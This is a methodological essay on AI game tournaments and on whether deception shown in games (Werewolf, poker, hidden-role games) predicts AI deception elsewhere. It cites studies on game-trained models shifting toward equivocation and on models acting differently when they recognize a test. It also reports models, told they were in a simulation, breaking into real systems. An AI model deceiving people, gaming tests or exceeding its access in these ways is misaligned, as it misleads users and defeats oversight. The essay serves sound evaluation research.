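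Another problem with the training explanation is that Liang describes Sonnet as the only model that kept trying to work with others, although Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was also playing. Whatever made Sonnet seek truces was apparently not common to all of Anthropic's models. The contest also had no version of Sonnet with different training, so it could not measure how much the training hurt Sonnet's performance.

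The personas the models wrote for themselves do not match these characters well either. Sonnet called itself a "survivor who learned to bite". GPT-5.4, which killed the most opponents, described itself as calm and "low-ego". Grok named itself ZoneReaper, but wrote in its persona file that it should shoot only when it had a very high chance of hitting. A persona could start as a description of whatever had worked in the first few games, then influence later games through the prompt.

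OpenRouter could test this by swapping Sonnet's and Grok's persona files and running more games. If Sonnet became aggressive and Grok sought truces, the characters would come mostly from the files. If both kept their old styles, Liang's explanation would be more plausible, although differences in skill could still account for some of the difference between them.

Portrayals of the models as characters spread more widely than tables of results. johny's Slovak-language *Battle Royale AI modelov* repeated that Grok showed no inhibitions and that Sonnet's truces made its position much harder. In the earlier AI Diplomacy stream, o3 came across as a manipulator and Claude as a loyal ally. Such stories probably exaggerate how stable the differences between models are, since a few memorable messages are enough to give a model a reputation.

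### Highlights without a total

Liang introduces the article's nine highlights with the remark "The moments are the part I kept showing people." Three show kills made with cars. In one, Grok rams three opponents in 21 turns, and in another it steals a rival's car and kills the rival with it. Liang writes that ramming was Grok's strategy for 30 games.

Cars accounted for only ten of the contest's 301 eliminations (3%), compared with 33% for the zone, and the three highlights contain six of those ten. GPT-5.4 mini made two of the car kills, so Grok made at most eight, and at least 22 of Grok's 30 kills came some other way. Liang helpfully published the totals that make this calculation possible.

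Published examples of deception show that a model can deceive, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. Suppose a model carries out an elaborate betrayal in 1% of its games. Over 386 games, the number used for Patel's Blood on the Clocktower ranking, it would do this about four times, which is enough for a striking video. A model that betrayed someone in half of its games could produce a video that looked much the same.

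Editors also tend to drop dull failures, which makes models look more skillful than they are, though some failures still get through. In a forum discussion of Kelly's announcement, one viewer described a highlighted game of Werewolf in which the werewolf confessed in the last round. Another complained that the organizers had curated the poker hands and that, with such strong cards, nobody folded. Neither comment is verified, but if the second is right, the broadcast misrepresented normal poker, where folding is common.

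Kelly announced highlights of "the best Werewolf models", and Google wrote that it had selected a sample of matches for the 2025 chess exhibition. Neither announcement gives the rule for choosing the highlights or matches. An organizer could pick some of the broadcast games at random and caption the rest with how often such moments occurred, such as "one of 12 false role claims in 400 games", so that viewers would still see the best moments but also know how rare they were.

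### Displayed reasoning

Many contests show a model's written reasoning beside its moves, which gives commentators something to explain. Kelly writes that the chess models' "thoughts" reveal strategic reasoning about familiar concepts such as king safety. But the text may not accurately describe how a model chose its move. Sometimes the prompt also mentions the audience. *POKER ARENA* tells each bot to include its private reasoning with every action and adds that "only spectators see this", so a bot may write partly for them.

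*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin et al., 2026) describes a "knowing–doing" gap between models' reasoning and their poker actions. Training a model to imitate good play and rewarding it for individual steps improved the style of its reasoning but did not make its play accurate enough. Fluent talk about odds and ranges of hands is therefore weak evidence that a model is playing well.

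A routine note can look sinister when it is read as a motive. Liang writes that a robot running on Grok would have thought of its target as "+5 points". The phrase echoes a note Grok wrote after ramming an opponent in a game that awarded five points per kill. The note restated the scoring rule, so it is not evidence of how Grok would treat a person.

Displayed reasoning is more useful when researchers treat it as a prediction of the model's move. They can check whether each move follows from the plan the model wrote beforehand, and publish how often it does. A stronger test is to edit the plan and let the model continue. If the edit should have changed the move but didn't, the written plan probably had little influence on the choice.

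### Organizers with a stake in the result

Kaggle's Game Arena is not independent of every entrant, because Google has owned Kaggle since 2017 and enters its own Gemini models. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, nevertheless describes it as an "independent, public benchmarking platform". Chess.com's *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final* calls it "Google's Kaggle Game Arena".

The February event was good publicity for Google. Kelly's post reported that Gemini models held the top two places in chess and Werewolf, and the closing chess match was between two Google models. The organizers chose those two players by rank, which is a reasonable rule. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* put Gemini at the top of all the rankings, though Kelly had claimed this only for chess and Werewolf and had said the full poker leaderboard would come out two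 days later.

Google's published material provides safeguards. Rivals can inspect the code of the harnesses and games, and outsiders can use the records of play to check individual results and recalculate the ratings. Crude favoritism is also unlikely because some of the results are awkward for Google, including OpenAI's victory in the first chess exhibition and its lead in poker.

Subtler influence would be harder to detect. An organizer chooses the games, the wording of the prompts and when to publish a ranking. Kelly's Werewolf table, for example, showed the standings of January 22, eleven days before the announcement. Harness design can also matter, as the rating gains after one update showed. A developer that tests a harness mainly on its own models may unintentionally produce one that suits them. Missing games, such as Gemini 4 Carbon's in poker, can also affect a combined ranking.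 None of this is evidence that Google tilted a result. Any bias would probably favor the organizer's models, but readers cannot tell how large it is from the published ratings alone.

An outside group could reduce the risk by choosing the games and finalizing the harness before any developer tested a model on it. Repeating part of the ranking with a harness written by a competitor would show how much the choice of harness affected the results.

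OpenRouter has a different kind of stake, because it earns money when customers choose among many models, whether or not Grok or Claude wins. Liang's article ends by promoting a service that chooses for them. The article emphasizes that Grok cost $0.97 per win and Sonnet $26.78, which supports the case for comparing models. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, which never won a game, earned the most points per dollar, with 35.0 to Grok's 31.3.

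An organizer who uses showmanship can also use sound methods. Takahashi (2026), in *Using WWE to evaluate how good AI models are at human reasoning*, reports that wrestlers staged an attack on Kenny Rosenblatt, head of the games company Arkadium, at an industry event to advertise a talk about testing AI models on Arkadium's games. Rosenblatt's GameLab project nevertheless designed its gin rummy tests carefully. According to Gamelab's *Can frontier AI models actually play Gin Rummy?*, every pair of models plays the same number of games, then replays each deal with the seats swapped.

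### What an audience pays for

Good evidence can be expensive, and publicity helps pay for it. Kaggle's poker benchmark had cost a little over $1 million in model fees by October 2026, far more than most academic groups could spend on such a benchmark. Sponsors also fund prizes. *Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard* (Sreedhar, 2026) describes a contest hosted by OpenAI, the investment firm Sequoia Capital and the trading firm Citadel Securities, with a $100,000 grand prize for student teams that build poker programs. A Sequoia partner said the event was not for recruiting, though trading firms have long used poker for that purpose. Even if they were recruiting, the sponsors would have little reason to favor one program over another.

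Expert commentators can notice things that a score doesn't show. At PokerBattle.ai, it took an experienced player reading the models' reasoning to find that many apparent bluffs were misread hands. Experts can also direct viewers to the larger body of data. Boeree interviewed a Google DeepMind employee during the February event, and the video's title, quoted in *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions* (Big Al, 2026), mentions the 900,000 hands played.

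Public contests also tend to leave better records than private tests. OpenRouter lets anyone replay its 30 games and read the files the models wrote, so readers can check Liang's account of Claude and Grok against the games.

An exhibition does little damage to the evidence if the organizers also run a larger ranking and clearly distinguish the two. Readers can also check one against the other, as in chess, where o3 came first in both. Even when the results differ, the exhibition's knockout games are worth studying for how the models played.

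### What an organizer should publish

Some details of a contest are convincing only if the organizers publish them before the first game: the rule for choosing entrants, the number of games, the scoring, the main measure of success and the method for selecting games to broadcast. The main measure belongs on this list because different measures can favor different entrants. In OpenRouter's contest, Grok led on wins, GPT-5.4 on kills and DeepSeek on points per dollar. For a follow-up called RoyaleBench, Liang plans to fix the scoring formula, map and opponents before opening it to submissions.

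After the contest, the organizer should publish:

- **Complete records.** These should cover every game, including abandoned ones, with the full prompts, the models' original replies, and the versions of the models and harness.
- **Results for each pairing and role, with intervals.** Forfeits need separate figures. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* presents a method that estimates a model's reliability separately from its skill in valid games, and applies it to about 38,000 matches from TextArena.
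- **Rates of deception.** A count of lies or broken promises needs a definition, the number of opportunities and an estimate of how often the judge is wrong.
- **Results under another prompt.** Even a small rerun with neutral wording would show whether the instructions produced the behavior.
- **A check for collusion.** Softmax's poker arena measures how much each pair of entrants gives up to each other compared with the rest of the field. It reports suspected soft play and chip dumping but does not change the scores.
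- **Interests.** Readers need to know who paid, which entrants belong to the organizer or a sponsor, and who could test the harness in advance.

An organizer who cannot do all of this should prioritize the complete records, because other researchers can calculate most of the statistics from them. Those researchers cannot recover trial runs the organizer discarded or financial interests it did not disclose.

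## Whether behavior in a game predicts behavior outside it

Even a complete record of a contest describes only what agents did in a game. To conclude from it that an agent would deceive people elsewhere, a reader has to accept three premises:

1. The agent deceived another player.
2. It did so because it has a stable tendency to deceive.
3. The same tendency operates in other settings.

Modest doubts about each premise add up. If each of the three premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be 0.8³, or about 51%.

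### Other explanations for a lie

Contests often give good evidence that an agent deceived someone, because the rules assign roles and the logs contain private reasoning. But an agent that has misunderstood the game can look deceptive. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that builds games to draw out a chosen behavior, such as betrayal. In one game, a model mistook the number of players in a berth for a payoff and wrongly concluded that an ally had betrayed it, so it tried to recruit partners.

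An agent that deceives in a game may have a stable tendency to deceive, or it may have followed its assigned role, imitated human players in its training data, or recognized a test and behaved as it would only in a test. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the setting.

| Why the agent deceived | The role becomes optional | The game is unfamiliar | The task no longer looks like a test |
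|---|---|---|---|
| It followed its role | Less deception | No change | No change if the role stays the same |
| It imitated human players | No change | Less deception | Depends on how people behave in that task |
| It recognized a test | No change | No change | More or less deception |
| It has a stable tendency | No change | No change | No change |

A model's behavior in a game can have several causes at once. A model playing a werewolf may lie because its role calls for it and imitate people in choosing what to say, as Cicero may have done with its false excuses in Diplomacy.

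An agent that lies only because of its role could still cause harm outside games, because people assign roles there too. For example, a model that lies whenever its instructions reward lying might mislead customers if a company told it to maximize sales.

An agent that recognizes a test might lie freely because it thinks nobody will be hurt, or behave unusually well because it expects to be judged. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real systems, because a misconfigured test had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, so telling a model it is in a simulation is not enough to keep its actions inside one.

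### The criticism of familiar games

Many tests of deception use Diplomacy, Among Us or Avalon, another hidden-role game. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) object in *LieCraft* that strategy guides for such games are widely available online, so a model may be repeating tactics it has memorized. They also cite the "magic circle", an idea from writing on game design, going back to the historian Johan Huizinga, that people suspend some of their normal social rules when they enter a game. A model that recognizes a game may do something similar.

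They built a new game in which players choose whether to deceive. Five players go through three missions, and each mission has the same steps:

1. Every player secretly chooses to be a Cooperator or a Defector. Defectors learn everyone's role.
2. The players pass around a hand of cards, and each secretly plays one that helps or sabotages the mission.
3. They see the shuffled cards, discuss who played what, and vote on whether to continue. A mission has up to five such rounds.
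4. The Cooperators can accuse one player of being a Defector.

A Cooperator sometimes has no helpful card to play, so a Defector can blame sabotage on bad luck. Even five Cooperators playing perfectly would produce three sabotage cards in about 9% of missions.

The game has ten themes, all with the same rules. One is a fantasy quest, and others include policing and insurance. In the insurance theme, a Defector denies valid claims for profit. Twelve models each played at least 30 games in every theme. The table shows how often five of the models chose to be Defectors.

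| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Insurance | Policing | Average of all ten themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 10% | 1% | 14% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88% | 17% | 5% | 13% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 85% | 0% | 88% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 87% | 77% | 78% | 80% |

Qwen2.5 fits the magic-circle idea well, since it usually defected in the fantasy quest and rarely did elsewhere. About nine tenths of Claude's defections were in two themes, fantasy and crime. But Gemma defected far more often in finance and policing than in fantasy. Across all twelve models, the average defection rate was 40% in fantasy and 27% in the other nine themes, but one of those nine, finance, had a rate of 46%. A game-like setting is therefore only one of several influences, and a test that used a single theme could have ranked Gemma among the most honest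 models or the least honest, depending on the theme.

Gemini's steady rate looks most like a stable tendency. It could also reflect an attempt to maximize points, because the designers gave Defectors a higher expected score to make up for their risk. If so, the attempt went badly, since Gemini finished second from last in the skill ranking. Claude, which nearly always cooperated, finished first. Honesty may not have hurt Claude's results, so its record does not show that it would stay honest if doing so made it score worse.

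A further experiment suggests that the choice of role depends partly on the model's safety training. Olson and colleagues altered open models to make them less likely to refuse requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models chose to defect much more often, while the Qwen and Llama models changed less. The rules and rewards were the same, so the difference came from the models. But the alteration may have damaged the models in other ways, since they also became worse at achieving their goals.

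The new game avoids memorized strategies and forced roles, but it still has cards, votes and points. A model can recognize a game from such features even when the scenario is about running a hospital.

### From one game to another

If models have general tendencies, knowing which model is playing should help predict what happens in a new game. Gu and colleagues provide some evidence from a system that adapted existing games and invented new ones, producing 204 scenarios aimed at six behaviors. Five models, instructed to play to win, played each scenario three times. They attempted deception in 55% of the episodes designed for it and covert coordination in 13%.

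In 60 scenarios, the researchers could compare the altered game with the original. The alterations raised attempts at the target behavior by an average of 10.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.1). For deception, the increase was 5.9 points (interval −4.5 to 17.6), so the alterations may not have increased it.

The researchers then forecast behavior in 16 games that they had kept out of the training data. They scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the behavior occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

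| Information used in the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| How common the behavior is overall | 0.2139 |
| The same, plus the model's identity and objective | 0.2141 |
| The rules, the model's identity and 16 examples, read by a language model | 0.1965 |

Knowing which model was playing did not improve the simple forecast. This is weak evidence against large, general differences between models, though these five may just have been alike. The language model's forecast was 8% better, but its confidence interval (0.150 to 0.246) includes the simple forecasts' scores. Most of the other methods the researchers tried did worse than the simple forecasts.

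The sample also excluded Claude models because they refused to take part. A refusal is evidence about a model's disposition, so a study of dispositions would do better to include refusals in its results.

An agent's tendencies may also come as much from its harness, the software around the model, as from the model itself. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us inside Minecraft, where agents see a three-dimensional world and can deceive through movement as well as speech, for example by pretending to work on a task or running away after a kill. When the harness gave impostors only a first-person view instead of the full map, they made no kills in ten games. The researchers then restored the map, kept the models fixed, and varied the harness's memory, planning, reflection and prompts over 192 matches. Each component had a setting that raised the impostors'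 win rate, and under the more successful settings, impostors tended either to stalk and flee more or to invent more stories. A company that uses the same model with different software may therefore see different behavior.

### What experiments with people found

Economists have faced the same problem with *social preference games*, which measure traits such as generosity and trust. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how to split a sum of money with a stranger.

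*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) tested the same people inside and outside the lab, over three days of one week. On the first day, participants reported how often they had done things such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven games for real money. On the third, they did an unrelated task and, as they left, faced one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help someone. Behavior in the games did not significantly explain any of the staged or reported behaviors.

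The version published in 2019, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, also pools earlier studies. The average correlation between behavior in a game and behavior outside the lab was 0.14, and only 39.7% of the correlations were statistically significant. At that average, behavior in the game accounts for about 2% of the variation in behavior outside it. If both measures follow a normal distribution, someone who is more generous than average in the game has about a 54% chance of being more generous than average outside it.

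Games can predict behavior better if they resemble it. In Wang and Navarro-Martinez's *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (2023), all participants except some control groups played one or two versions of the dictator game in the lab. A few days later, the researchers paid participants €15 in small notes and coins, then had a charity collector approach them in a square outside. The game's correlation with donations rose sharply as the researchers made the game more like the encounter in the square, with a recipient in real need, money the player had earned, and face-to-face contact. Its correlation with interest in volunteering, measured weeks later by whether people opened a link in an email, did not rise.

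In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) had people play three games on seven occasions and tracked their helpful acts for 14 days. The games predicted behavior much better when the researchers combined many observations.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that generosity in games and in daily life truly correlate at 0.5, but single observations are so noisy that two of the same kind correlate at only r = 0.2. One game and one act would then correlate at

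0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.1.

The reliability of an average of k observations is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which gives 0.64 for seven games and 0.78 for 14 days. The averages would correlate at

0.5 × √(0.64 × 0.78) ≈ 0.35.

The tendency is the same in both cases, but a study with one game and one act would probably miss it.

Researchers can easily run a language model thousands of times, but they have few models to compare. Game Arena's combined leaderboard covers 39. With 39 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.32 to be statistically significant, and detecting a true correlation of 0.14 four times out of five would take about 400 models. Models from the same company also resemble one another, so 39 models provide less information than 39 unrelated people.

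Researchers also need to decide in advance what a game should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, point out that if a game fails to predict some behavior, its defenders can say it was never meant to, and if it succeeds, they can find an analogy afterward. In 34 papers from leading economics journals that linked such games to real settings, even the most common category, social and household interactions, appeared in only 32%. AI contests have the same problem, because nobody has settled whether a lie in Werewolf should predict false claims to customers, hidden mistakes in code, or neither.

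### Training a model on games

Another way around the shortage of models is to change one model and see whether its behavior shifts both in games and elsewhere. He, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They first trained it to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won, then rewarded it for winning Werewolf and two other hidden-role games against Google's Gemma 3 27B.

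| Win rate | Untrained | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games, against Gemma | 33% | 57% | 81% |
| Three new games, against Gemma | 39% | 40% | 54% |
| All six games, majority side, new opponent | 31% | 41% | 57% |
| All six games, hidden side, new opponent | 27% | 38% | 38% |

The reward training made the model better at finding hidden players, even against an opponent it had never met. As a hidden player, it improved greatly against Gemma but not at all against the new opponent, which suggests that it had learned to fool Gemma specifically. The gain in new games is uncertain, since a model from a second run of the same training won only 38% of them. The trained model's rating across 17 social games also rose, mainly because of gains in hidden-role games. Its ratings in bluffing games and in simple payoff games like the prisoner's dilemma did not change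 significantly.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had less success when they rewarded only winning. Their model's win rate in Werewolf peaked near 88% and then fell to about 38%. Rewards for identifying roles and steering votes worked better. Villagers trained this way won between 72% and 96% of their games against nine different models playing the werewolves. The imitation stage may explain why a simple reward worked better for He and colleagues, who also replayed each deal eight times and compared the results. This makes it easier to separate good play from a lucky deal.

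To test behavior outside games, He and colleagues used AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to conceal unfavorable information. The untrained model told outright falsehoods in 62% of the conversations.

| Response in AI-LieDar | After imitation | After the longest reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Outright falsehood | 47% | 31% |
| Partial lie (concealing or equivocating) | 27% | 45% |
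| Other, including truthful answers | 26% | 24% |

After training, the model deceived in a different way but was no more truthful. Counting only outright falsehoods would have suggested that training had halved its dishonesty.

The same shift appeared in the games. From the end of the imitation stage to the end of the longest reward training, statements that hidden players knew to be false fell from 13% to 7% of their speeches, while accusations against players they knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. Such an accusation can still be a lie, but other players have no record to check it against. A model that wins by avoiding claims others can disprove may have learned a habit that is also useful in ordinary conversation.

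This is better evidence of a link between games and other tasks than any ranking of models, because the researchers changed one model and saw similar shifts in both. But it comes from one small model and simulated conversations. The longest training also made the model worse at new games, where it sometimes produced nonsense. Giving another copy of the model the same amount of training on games without deception would show whether the deceptive games taught it to equivocate or the training had a more general effect.

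*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that misaligned samples were enough to produce dishonest behavior even when they made up just 1% of the training data. Those samples did not come from games that permit lying, so the result is a reason to test models after game training but does not show what the tests will find.

### When the motive does not matter

For some safety questions, it doesn't matter why a model lied. If GPT-6 Astra can sacrifice a teammate in Blood on the Clocktower to make a false claim believable, it can plan and carry out that kind of deception, whether it was following its role, copying human players or playing along with a test. A developer who had argued that the model couldn't plan this way would be wrong. The model also wouldn't need a motive of its own, because a criminal could tell it to deceive someone.

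This argument is sound within its limits and needs only the first of the three premises. But a game shows only that a model can deceive particular opponents under particular rules. The model that He and colleagues trained became much better at hiding from Gemma but no better at hiding from another model, so even skill at deception may not carry over. People outside a game can also check documents, ask colleagues or take a week to think, which Werewolf players cannot do.

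A model's failure in a game is weak evidence that it is safe. Several teams in the MindGames contest said their models tended to avoid lying when playing as mafia, but a different prompt or further training might change that.

### Better tests of transfer

A good test of disposition would offer a workable honest option that lowers a model's score, and researchers would vary the size of the reduction. In a hypothetical trading game between two models, for example, telling the truth might lower a model's score by 0, 2 or 5 points.

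| Cost of honesty | Model A lies | Model B lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 30% |
| 2 points | 5% | 30% |
| 5 points | 60% | 30% |

Model A lies less on average than Model B, 22% compared with 30%. But A lies when it has much to gain, while B lies regardless of the benefit, perhaps out of confusion. If these patterns carry over outside the game, A would be more honest than B in routine work but less honest in an important negotiation, which the average rates alone don't show.

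The game should be unfamiliar so that the model cannot rely on memorized strategies. Researchers should present it in several themes, as in *LieCraft*. They would then give the same model, with the same harness, a matching task that does not look like a game, such as buying supplies for a customer who has told it their budget. Some versions could contain many obvious signs of a test and others only a few, to show whether the model behaves differently when the test is easier to recognize.

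The researchers would publish their forecasts before seeing any data from real use, stating which behavior they expect, in which tasks and how often, and how they will count refusals. For example, they might forecast that Model A will misstate the customer's budget in 2% of small purchases and 40% of large ones. They could then calculate a Brier score and compare it with the score of forecasts based on an ordinary honesty test. The game adds predictive information only if forecasts based on it score better than those based on the honesty test.

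They should also name tasks the game is not expected to predict, like volunteering in the dictator game experiment. If a score in a deception game predicted success at arithmetic as well as it predicted false claims to customers, the score would probably be measuring general ability.
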